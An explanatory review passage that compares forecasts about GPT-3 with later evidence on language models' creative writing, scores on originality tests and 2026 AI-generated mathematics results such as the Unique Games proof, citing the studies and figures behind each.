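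GPT-6 Astra also did less well on practical work than on mathematics. OpenAI reported that, even with credit for partly finished tasks, it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. On AutomationBench, a test of professional work, it scored 41.4%, the best result among the models OpenAI listed. OpenAI gave no human scores for either test, so these figures do not show how far the model is from human performance.

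Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra handles extremely difficult problems but has great trouble working out what the user wants, and that most of the feedback on it was negative. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they fit the way such models learn, since reinforcement learning on problems with known answers probably gives a model little practice with unclear requests.

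## Creative writing

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem but not whether a story is good, so researchers have to ask readers, who often disagree. The 2020 benchmark forecasts left out creative writing, as Barba acknowledged. The evidence at the time came from an experiment with news articles and from samples that early users published.

### The news-article experiment

Brown and colleagues took the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from the news site newser.com and had GPT-3 and its seven smaller versions write articles for them. Each model first received three real news articles as examples. The generated articles averaged 200 words, and a program selected them so that nobody could pick out the best. For each model, about 80 people in the United States read a mixture of real and generated articles and rated each one on a five-step scale from "very likely written by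 a human" to "very likely written by a machine". The table gives the share of right answers, leaving out "I don't know".

| Source of the generated articles | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| a deliberately bad model, as a check on readers' attention | 86% |
| 125 million parameters | 76% |
| 350 million | 61% |
| 760 million | 68% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% |
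| 13 billion | 55% |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 52% |

Readers could barely tell GPT-3's articles from real ones. They were right 52% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. In a second test with 12 Reuters stories, GPT-3's versions averaged about 500 words, and readers were again right 52% of the time. The article that fooled the most people reported a split in the United Methodist Church, and readers judged it correctly only 12% of the time.

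By this measure GPT-3 was already big enough, so forecasters could not extrapolate from the results. The results are also little evidence of literary quality, because news reports follow a familiar pattern and an ordinary one can pass as human. Brown and colleagues did not ask readers which article was better, and the readers were members of the public, not editors. GPT-3 also did not have to get its facts right, though Brown and colleagues noted that invented facts could reveal that a model had written the article. A short story has to keep its characters and plot consistent and be worth reading.

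### Early fiction and poetry

Branwen tried GPT-3 in June 2020 and published a long collection of its poems, dialogues, jokes and literary parodies. Branwen found many of them witty and beautiful, and thought that with a good prompt, GPT-3's average poem was better than those of almost all teenage poets. But Branwen had written the prompts with care and selected every published sample.

Branwen also estimated that finding one good poem meant reading a few hundred samples from the smallest GPT-2, 50 to 100 from the largest, and only three to five from GPT-3. If the number kept falling as fast as it did between the last two models, a model about ten times larger than GPT-3 would write a good poem at nearly every attempt. None of the forecasters used this measure, and it would have been unreliable because it depends on one enthusiast's taste and on short pieces.

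Unselected output was less impressive. Arram Sabeti, another early user, had GPT-3 write story openings from four slightly different prompts and published the first five results for each. Four of 24 attempts produced something other than a story, such as a summary or a copyright notice, according to arr.am's *GPT-3* (2020). He wrote in arr.am's *The Generative Age* that GPT-3's text was generally coherent for only a paragraph or two, but that picking the best of several paragraphs could give surprisingly good results.

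Branwen expected three of GPT-3's weaknesses to limit its creative work:

- **Length.** Because of GPT-3's 2,048-token limit, the beginning of a long story dropped out of view before the end. Branwen considered this fixable.
- **Repetition.** GPT-3 easily fell into loops, and the largest GPT-2 had seemed almost as prone to them as the smallest. Branwen suspected that the cause was training on prediction alone. Once a model's own text drifts away from anything a person would write, it has had no practice in getting back on course.
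- **Rhyme.** Tokens hide the spelling and sound of words. Branwen predicted that larger models would rhyme only slightly better, and DeepMind's Gopher still could not write rhyming poetry.

The prediction about rhyme did not hold for long. By 2024, researchers were studying poems by ChatGPT, and nearly all of them rhymed, though one ended a couplet with "That helps us to cope and to cope". OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-3.5, the model that wrote them, so it is unclear from these poems whether size, training or something else improved the rhyming.

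### Stories judged by professional writers

*Art or Artifice?* (2023), by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, compared 12 stories from The New Yorker, each 1,000 to 2,400 words long, with stories by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1.3. The researchers summarized each New Yorker plot in one sentence, and each model wrote a story from every summary, making 48 stories including the originals. The models tended to write too little, so the researchers had them expand their drafts, up to 20 times, until the lengths roughly matched. This may have made the models' stories worse.

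Eight writers and teachers of writing proposed 126 criteria, which the researchers condensed into 14 yes-or-no tests. Ten other experts, including literary agents, creative writing professors and published writers, then applied the tests to the stories without knowing who wrote them. Three experts judged each story.

| Test | The New Yorker | Claude 1.3 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parts form a satisfying whole | 91.7% | 55.6% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
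| The ending feels earned | 91.7% | 33.3% | 19.4% | 8.3% |
| No clichés | 91.7% | 19.4% | 44.4% | 2.8% |
| Original form | 63.9% | 0% | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| Average of all 14 tests | 84.7% | 30.0% | 27.9% | 8.7% |

The experts ranked the New Yorker story first in 89% of comparisons. They often disagreed about individual tests but largely agreed on how many tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69.

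The New Yorker is a very high standard, and the study included no stories by amateurs, so it does not show how the models compared with an ordinary person. The experts took Claude's stories for an amateur's work more often than for a machine's. The results also did not follow model size. *Art or Artifice?* lists Claude 1.3 at 52 billion parameters, less than a third of GPT-3's size and smaller than GPT-4. Claude passed slightly more tests than GPT-4, and the experts ranked it second almost twice as often.

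### Poems judged by general readers

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh got a very different result with poetry in 2024. They chose five fairly short poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary American poet Dorothea Lasky. ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, imitated each poet, and the researchers used the first five poems it produced, regardless of quality. According to Scimex's *AI-generated poetry preferred to human-written verse*, 1,634 people each read ten poems and tried to tell the human ones from the imitations. They did slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, other readers rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and originality. Those told nothing about the authors preferred ChatGPT's poems.

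Porter and Machery thought the readers preferred ChatGPT's poems because they were easier to understand. When explaining their guesses, readers more often said that human poems made no sense than that ChatGPT's did, so they may have taken difficulty as a sign that a machine wrote the poem. Most had little experience of poetry, and 90.4% read it a few times a year or less, but the more experienced readers guessed no better.

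Ernest Davis, who had tested GPT-3 with Marcus in 2020, accepted the explanation in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024) but objected to the claim that the two kinds of poem are indistinguishable. He found that almost all of ChatGPT's imitations used a regular meter, and that most were in four-line stanzas with one of two simple rhyme schemes. A rule based on stanzas and rhymes correctly classified about 88% of each kind of poem. The imitations did not resemble the poets' styles, except that those of Shakespeare were sonnets. One imitation of Chaucer quoted the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*.

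Davis also noted that the real poems were rather difficult, and that readers might have preferred human poets who wrote for a wide audience, such as Kipling or Frost. The experiment therefore shows that readers with little interest in poetry liked simple verse, which a descendant of GPT-3 could already write. If pleasing such readers counts as human-level poetry, models reached that level by 2024 at the latest, but by Davis's standard they were nowhere near it.

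### Prompting and fine-tuning on an author's books

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which experts and general readers judged the same texts. The researchers hired 28 writers from leading American graduate programs in creative writing to write passages of up to 450 words, for $75 each, in the styles of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. The writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen, and had as much time as they wanted.

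Models did the same task under two conditions:

1. **Prompting.** GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and samples as the writers.
2. **Fine-tuning.** The researchers bought the complete works of 30 of the authors and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o wrote a description of each passage, and a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author then trained on turning the descriptions back into the author's text. The researchers left out the passages they would use in the test.

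The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between a human passage and a model's without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which divide the odds of a reader choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose AI 74% of the time, the odds are 0.74/0.26, or 2.85, for the AI passage and 0.35 for the human one, so the ratio is about 8. The table converts the ratios back into shares.

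| Readers | Question | Chose AI over a person, prompted models | Chose AI over a person, fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Writers | better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | better written | 57% | 70% |

The fine-tuned models were no larger than GPT-4o, the model they started from. Training one and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81. Imitations were no better for authors with more text to train on, so a small amount of the right text was evidently enough.

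The gain came partly from removing habits typical of AI prose. Pangram, an AI-writing detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The writers tended to prefer passages that Pangram rated as less likely to be AI, but only before fine-tuning. Clichés explained 16% of that effect, and the three features of style that Chakrabarty and colleagues measured explained 25% together, so most of it remains unexplained.

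The two conditions cannot be compared exactly, because only GPT-4o was available for fine-tuning and the second condition covered fewer authors. The task also suited the models, because fine-tuning trained them to imitate a particular author, while the human writers had to set aside their own voices. A 450-word passage also needs no plot, and Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote that models could not yet keep a long narrative coherent without human help.

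In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 expert judges and 131 general readers compare human and AI writing. The experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases when the models were only prompted, but preferred the AI writing in 62% of cases after fine-tuning. The general readers preferred the AI writing in both cases. In interviews afterward, the experts said that preferring AI passages had shaken their confidence in their taste and made them question what good writing is.

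### Post-training and sameness

A fine-tuned model writes better than the same model given only a prompt, so the prompted model's weaker writing was not due to its size. Several studies attribute the weakness to post-training, the later training on demonstrations, human preferences and tasks that a program can score.

The Allen Institute for AI released copies of one 32-billion-parameter model in its open OLMo family from successive stages of training, so researchers can see how training changes the model's writing. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut off 3,023 New Yorker stories partway through and had each copy continue them. They measured how the continuations moved between topics, what emotion each sentence expressed, and how much style varied from story to story.

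| Measure | Human authors | After pretraining | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of the steps between topics | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Emotionally neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variation in style between stories (human authors = 1) | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

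People's stories stay on one subject and then jump to another, while the finished model's stories move in more even steps. Li and colleagues also used stories from a self-publishing site and writing workshops. Human authors wrote very differently in the three settings, but the finished model wrote in nearly the same style in all of them.

Li and colleagues considered whether post-training might simply do what a good editor does, removing excess and making the style consistent. They rejected this partly because, they wrote, the finished model was further from human writers on emotion than the model before post-training. But in their own figures, the finished model is closer to people on conflict and surprise than the earlier model was. Their stronger reason is that the finished model least resembles the New Yorker stories, which professional editors shaped. The study did not survey readers,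 so it shows that the prose became more uniform, but not whether people enjoyed it less.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones before post-training, but less varied stories after post-training on instructions. Asking for several different stories at once helped but did not close the gap. The researchers had models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters write stories that began "Once upon a time". Another model then labeled each story's main character, location, genre and other features, and the researchers measured how much the labels varied.

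Springer and colleagues think larger models wrote less varied stories because they fit their training data more closely, and the data used in post-training contain a narrower range of content than the web. Adding more post-training examples also reduced variety, as expected if they are right. The study measured the variety of the stories, not their quality, so it cannot show whether larger models write better ones.

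Stories written by language models can be strikingly alike. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute, using simple requests such as "Write a story." At least one of the same eleven words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. More than half had a lighthouse, and 26.5% had a character called Elias, a name about 900 times as common in these stories as in contemporary novels.

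Hamilton and Mimno then searched OLMo's training data for the source of the 11 words. The words were rare in the web text used for pretraining. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data (about 4%) contained any of them, but the words were more common in the later stages, which train on preferences and rewards. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that these stages steer models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories. They used small, cheap models but report that larger models of the same families behave similarly.

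*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) found that models without post-training were better at creative writing and other tasks that call for unpredictable output. Post-trained models wrote pleasant but less original prose. Among the tested models, those with higher scores on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks. If that holds generally, a forecast based on benchmark scores could predict that models will get better at writing fiction when they will get worse.

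Some researchers have reduced the sameness without making models larger. Springer and colleagues added short descriptions of topic and content to the pretraining text, and taught the model to write such a description before each answer. Post-training then changed only the writing that followed the description, not how the model chose it. A model with 2.5 billion parameters kept about 85% of the variety it would otherwise have lost. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 wrote more varied stories after training on up to 12,000 additional examples. Varied, general-purpose instructions helped more than the same number of story prompts.

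### Longer fiction by current models

Newer models still plot stories differently from people. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) started with 10,272 stories from published books. A model turned each one into a writing prompt, and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, wrote a story from every prompt. The stories averaged about 4,750 words, more than 20 times the length of the news articles in the 2020 test.

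Russell and colleagues then described each story by several hundred narrative features, such as how often it jumps in time or whether the narrator explains the theme. A classifier using only the features unrelated to style separated human from AI stories with a score of 93.2 out of 100. It did just as well after the researchers edited the AI stories to disguise their style. The AI stories explained their themes too openly and tended to have tidy plots with a single line of action. Human authors used more flashbacks and gave their main characters more morally ambiguous choices. The five models' stories also resembled one another more than the human stories did.

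Stories that differ from human ones are not necessarily worse. Russell and colleagues did not measure which stories readers preferred, and some readers like a tidy plot. But a model that always writes one kind of story falls short of human authors as a group, even if each of its stories is competent.

Current models can also recognize AI prose that general readers miss. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that, in a test of short stories, news articles and opinion pieces, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon correctly named the company behind 98% of the texts written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each company's models evidently have their own writing habits, despite the similarities that Hamilton and Mimno found.

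Some models still struggle with coherence and repetition in longer stories. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) describes four-chapter stories that averaged 6,500 to 9,400 words, depending on the model. The researchers had to request the stories chapter by chapter, and they dropped several models that cut stories short, repeated themselves or switched languages. Openly available models had the most trouble.

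How a model keeps track of a long story also matters. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) compares NarraWorld, a system that keeps organized notes on the story, with a method that gives the model the whole text so far. Human readers gave NarraWorld 84.5 points out of 100 and the full-text method 80.1. NarraWorld did better on plot, characters and style, while the full-text method was slightly better on coherence. The comparison covered only 15 stories. None was written by a person, so the scores do not measure how close either method comes to a human novelist.

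Human ratings of whole books are even less reliable. In *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), people rated book-length texts by several models after reading five passages from each. Their agreement was only 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such ratings are a weak basis for comparing models, let alone for deciding whether a model can write a good novel.

### Which readers to ask, and what to tell them

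Whether AI writing has reached human level depends partly on whose judgement counts. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, writers agreed with one another fairly well about which passage was better written. Their agreement was 0.41 for prompted models and 0.67 for fine-tuned ones, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement among general readers was only 0.08 and 0.12. General readers did prefer the AI writing overall, but their individual tastes varied widely.

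General readers are a better guide to what people will buy, while experts are better judges of whether a text meets literary standards. But the experts in this experiment had a stake in the result, since they were writers judging the machines they had competed against. The general readers' preference for AI writing does not seem limited to one group. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind quiz in The New York Times in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred AI.

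All these judgements were blind, and what readers believe about the author changes the result. Nature Asia reports that Porter and Machery tested this with the 696 people who rated poems. They told one group that people had written the poems, told another that AI had, and gave a third no information about the author. Readers who believed that AI had written the poems rated them lower on 13 qualities, whoever the real author was.

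Authors' names affect how people judge human writing too. Davis recalls an experiment that the critic I. A. Richards described in 1929, in which students read 13 poems without knowing who wrote them. Many praised minor verse and dismissed a sonnet by John Donne, whose reputation was then at its height.

Chakrabarty and colleagues did not test whether readers would still prefer AI passages if they knew who had written them. They suggested that a low price might persuade people to buy AI books anyway.

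## Originality and new ideas

Psychologists use short tests to measure how well people come up with new ideas. Researchers have given these tests to GPT-3 and many later models, so the scores offer a rough check on whether larger models are more original. In 2026, models also solved famous open problems in mathematics, a much harder test of originality.

### How the tests work

In the Alternative Uses Test, people list creative uses for an everyday object. For a brick, they might list a paperweight or, less obviously, sidewalk chalk. Raters who don't know where an answer came from usually score its originality from 1 to 5.

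A program can also score the answers by semantic distance. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers computed from the texts in which the word appears, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The distance between two words is

distance = 1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between their vectors. The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The further an answer is from the object, the more original it counts as.

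The Divergent Association Task uses the same measure. A person names ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible, and the score is 100 times the average distance between pairs of words. Usually only the first seven valid words count, which makes 21 pairs.

Psychologists usually define a creative idea as both original and useful, but the word task measures only originality. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) compared language models with two programs that have no creativity, one that picked random dictionary words and another that exploited the scoring method. Both programs scored higher than the models.

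The Alternative Uses Test is better in this respect because raters can mark down nonsense. It still measures only divergent thinking (the ability to produce many different answers), and psychologists disagree about how closely that corresponds to creativity. Neither test requires anyone to choose the best idea, develop it or find out whether it works.

### Students, online volunteers and chatbots

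*Putting GPT-3's Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test* (Stevenson, Smal and colleagues, 2022) compared GPT-3 with 42 psychology students at the University of Amsterdam. The students had two minutes to list uses for a book, a fork or a tin can. The researchers ran GPT-3 on the task 144 times. After removing invalid answers, they had 774 from the students and 781 from GPT-3.

Judges rated the students' answers as more original and slightly more surprising than GPT-3's, and the students' answers also had larger semantic distances. GPT-3's answers were more useful, by a margin about three times as large as the students' lead in originality. In both groups, more original answers tended to be less useful.

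The conditions partly favored GPT-3, because Stevenson and colleagues had tuned its instructions and settings, while the students got only brief instructions. Translating the students' answers from Dutch may also have removed some of their subtlety. The researchers expected GPT-3 to catch up on this test.

Chatbots overtook the average person within a year. Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, tested 256 people recruited online and three chatbots running on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a version of GPT-3. The people had 30 seconds for each of four objects. Each chatbot took the test 11 times, and six raters scored all the answers without being told that some came from AI.

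| Measure | People | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, average of all answers | 2.47 | 2.91 |
| Rating, average of the best answers | 3.18 | 3.61 |
| Rating of the best answers, highest-scoring person or session | 4.25 | 4.63 |
| Semantic distance, average of all answers | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Semantic distance of the best answers, highest-scoring person or session | 1.06 | 1.04 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average chatbot session beat about 80% of the people. This was partly because the chatbots rarely gave ordinary or confusing answers, while some people did. Koivisto and Grassini concluded that the best human ideas still matched or exceeded the chatbots' ideas. In the overall figures, however, people's best scores were higher only on semantic distance, by just 0.02. People also had more chances to produce an exceptional score, because there were 256 participants and 33 chatbot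 sessions.

*Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* repeated the experiment under the original conditions and then with different instructions and timing. AI had the higher average both times, but people's best answers improved under the new conditions, and AI's lead on those was no longer statistically significant. The 30-second limit had probably made the chatbots look better than they were.

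Some researchers give models far more help than people get. *CreativityPrism* (2025) prompts models to think about an object's shape, size and materials, then presses them for better answers in four rounds, warning them in the final round that it is their last chance.

Other studies found larger leads for GPT-4. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models*, gave 151 people and GPT-4 both tests and a third, in which they had to imagine the consequences of unlikely events. GPT-4 was more original on all three. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 beat 96% of people on the word task, while GPT-3.5 scored above the human average. GPT-4 got that result by always taking the most probable next token, which tends to produce the same list of words every time.

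The largest comparison, *Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller advantage for models. It used word-task scores from about 100,000 people. GPT-4 beat the average person, but the more creative half of the people averaged higher than any model, and the top tenth were further ahead. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) attributes such conflicting results mainly to differences in method. It compares models separately with more and less creative people, because a single human average hides the difference between the two groups.

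### Scores by model size and generation

The rise in originality from GPT-3 to GPT-4 fits the view that originality needed scale, since Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 64 times as much training compute. But OpenAI also changed its post-training between the two models, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of scale from that of post-training.

*Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) tested 14 models and found no sign that creativity had increased over the previous 18 to 24 months. All 14 beat the average person on the Alternative Uses Test, but only 0.28% of their answers were as good as the top 10% of human answers.

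*Beyond Divergent Creativity* found that smaller model families were often the most creative when the test also required words to fit a given context, which stops random words from scoring well. More advanced families gave more fitting but less novel words. The researchers suspect that post-training causes this. Springer and colleagues found a similar pattern in stories, where larger models wrote with less variety after post-training.

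The sizes of most of the commercial models in these studies are secret, and nobody has repeated the tests on a series like OpenAI's eight models of 2020, which differed almost only in size. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that models passed the average person on these tests around the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that further development did not bring them close to the most creative people.

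### One good idea and a varied set

A model can be more original than most people and still make a group's ideas less varied. Suppose 100 people each need a new use for a tin can. If they all ask the same chatbot, many of them may get the same few good ideas. If they think for themselves, most of their ideas will be worse, but the group will have a wider range to choose from, and the best may be better than any of the chatbot's.

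Stevenson and colleagues measured variety within a list by sorting the answers into categories and dividing the number of categories by the number of answers. Five uses of a fork that fall into two categories score 0.4. The students scored higher than GPT-3 on average. In pilot tests, Koivisto and Grassini found that their chatbots also tended to repeat some answers across separate sessions, so they ran no more than 11 sessions per chatbot. Treating each session as a separate person makes the chatbots seem more varied than they are.

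*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) showed both effects in one experiment, in which 293 people wrote stories of about eight sentences. Some wrote alone, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories.

Stories by writers who could get five ideas from GPT-4 scored about 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness than stories by people who wrote alone. Writers with low scores on the Divergent Association Task, a creativity test, gained the most. But the stories written with GPT-4's ideas were more similar to one another. The writers wrote the stories themselves, so the similarity did not come only from the model's prose style.

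### Research ideas judged by experts

Research ideas are a more demanding test than uses for a tin can, because experts can judge whether an idea is new to their field. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 49 language-processing researchers write ideas on set topics, and built a system around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do the same. The 79 experts who reviewed the ideas without knowing their source judged the AI's more novel than the researchers' but slightly less feasible. Stevenson and colleagues had found the reverse with GPT-3.

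The system generated thousands of candidate ideas, ranked them and selected the best. Many candidates were near-duplicates, so generating more produced few new ideas, and the model was also poor at judging which ones were good. Each researcher had limited time to write a single idea, so the study compared their quick proposals with the system's top picks from a long list.

A follow-up by the same group, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), tested whether the ideas worked. In the study, 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, spending more than 100 hours on each, and wrote short papers about the results. Ratings of the AI's ideas then fell much more than those of the human ideas, which ended up rated higher. Reviewers who only read proposals had evidently overrated the AI's ideas, perhaps because unusual proposals seem promising before anyone has tried them.

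### The Unique Games proof

Mathematics avoids this problem because a program can check whether an idea works. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. The papers include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to "an internal frontier model", whose size the company has not published.

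The conjecture concerns systems of equations such as

x₁ − x₂ = 3 (mod p)

where "mod p" means that only the remainder after dividing by p counts. If one set of values satisfies all the equations, finding it is easy. You guess the value of one variable, and the equations determine the rest. The conjecture covers systems in which the best values satisfy 99% of the equations. For a large enough p, even finding values that satisfy 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. It implies that for many optimization problems, no fast method can do even slightly better than a standard approximation, unless fast methods exist for that whole class.

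Attempts at a proof relied on error-correcting codes, which rewrite a value as a longer string so that a checker can detect errors by reading only a few positions. Those using two known codes, the Long Code and the Hadamard code, had got stuck, and OpenAI's model built a different code.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She wrote that the proof uses a "completely new bizarre code" and called it "alien craziness". She also found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help.

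Moshkovitz gave a calmer account after studying the proof for several weeks with Khot and other experts. The abstract of her talk, which Aaronson (2026) published in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, describes the main innovation as a new code, "Hadamard with a noise test". The model had therefore invented a new construction, but it was related to a code that specialists already knew, as new mathematics by people often is. Moshkovitz's judgement carries weight because she knew where the earlier attempts had failed.

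Human researchers had also been making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of MIT, a leading expert on the conjecture, heard rumors of the AI proof on September 11, and that three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone result.

### Originality in other results

Aaronson notes that a faster method for multiplying matrices, also in the release, takes a completely different approach from its predecessors. Another paper solved a problem about quantum computers that he and a colleague had posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most researchers had expected.

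*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a model's proof about which equations have solutions in fractions. Researchers had been stuck because they could not find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's proof does not need one. But OpenAI's paper on the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, describes its contribution as a way to make two existing methods work together. The result still astonished number theorists, so a surprising theorem does not have to come from a very new method.

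An earlier result also combined distant ideas. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. According to OpenAI, the key ingredients came from algebraic number theory, which is far from the geometry of the question. One theory in psychology holds that creative ideas come from connecting weakly related concepts, and the word task measures a crude version of that ability. The Erdős result also required a valid proof.

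### How much search the proofs took

A program could also find a proof by trying an enormous number of possibilities. Stevenson and colleagues thought brute force did not count as creativity, but they left open what does. OpenAI's figures for computation range from a single agent to thousands.

| | Navier–Stokes proof (September 2026) | Typical result of the October release |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents | about 10,000 | one |
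| Computation | 88 hours of joint work | about 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro use |
| Tokens written | 130 billion | very roughly 1 million to 20 million |
| Cost at customer prices | $15 million | very roughly $100 to $1,000 |

The Navier–Stokes agents wrote more than 40% as many tokens as GPT-3 was trained on, but that volume does not mean that they worked at random. About 100 of them began with a simpler set of equations, and their success after roughly 50 hours convinced OpenAI that the main problem was within reach.

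The October figures cover only the successes. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. If failed attempts took as much computation as successful ones, the model used about 32 hours of computation per result rather than three. OpenAI claims complete solutions for 63% of the 372 problems, or about 6% of all those the model tried.

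Even so, trial and error alone probably doesn't explain most of these results. A program can sometimes find a counterexample by testing many cases, but only 21% of the October results are counterexamples. Most of the rest prove or disprove a general statement, which requires an argument that covers infinitely many cases.

Outsiders can't yet check how the model found its proofs. Only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts, according to Leech and colleagues, and OpenAI did not publish the compute used for each problem. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that most came from a single prompt, which told the model to solve the problem even if it was "open". The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, thinks people should treat such claims as unverified until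 others can use the model and repeat the results. A Lean certificate lets a program check that a proof is correct, but it doesn't show how much searching the proof took.

### Credit for the Navier–Stokes result

OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. The proof is a weaker test of originality than the Unique Games proof because the approach came from people. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years showing that a carefully shaped force can make a fluid break down in this way. According to Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem*, most mathematicians had ignored this approach and studied fluids with no outside force.

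Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used such a force to prove breakdown for three sets of equations. The last were the Euler equations, the Navier–Stokes equations without friction. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that OpenAI started its own effort on September 1, 2026, the day it heard rumors of progress on a Millennium Prize problem. Buckmaster says the rumors were about his work with Alpöge and that OpenAI took up the same method.

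Buckmaster had also been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. OpenAI denies that its employees or agents saw the pair's work before its release, but said it could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Sam Altman said the two approaches appeared to be different, which Buckmaster disputes.

Even if OpenAI's account is right, the company knew that others were making progress on the problem, which helps in deciding where to spend $15 million of computation. The agents did go further than Buckmaster and Alpöge had. OpenAI says the agents proved breakdown for the Euler equations with no outside force before moving on to the equations with friction.

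### Solving problems and posing them

In 2020, people writing about GPT-3's creativity mostly meant poems, jokes and stories. They discussed scientific discovery less often, though Finnveden thought scientific insight mattered more than language. The Unique Games proof is creative by the standard definition, because its construction is new and it works. No score on the Alternative Uses Test could have predicted this kind of originality, since models' scores on that test had stopped rising by 2025.

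The limits of the models' originality are clearest in the choice of problem. People posed the Unique Games Conjecture, the Erdős problem and the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved with Anthropic's Claude in November 2026. The other results in the October release also answer existing questions.

Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that good conjectures are the scarce resource. Mathematicians have traditionally found new conjectures while struggling with old ones, so models that solve the old ones quickly could leave people fewer chances to find new ones. Defector also describes an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens and failed to get a realistic quantum theory of gravity. That problem has no precise statement for a program to check, and any theory would still have to agree with experiments.
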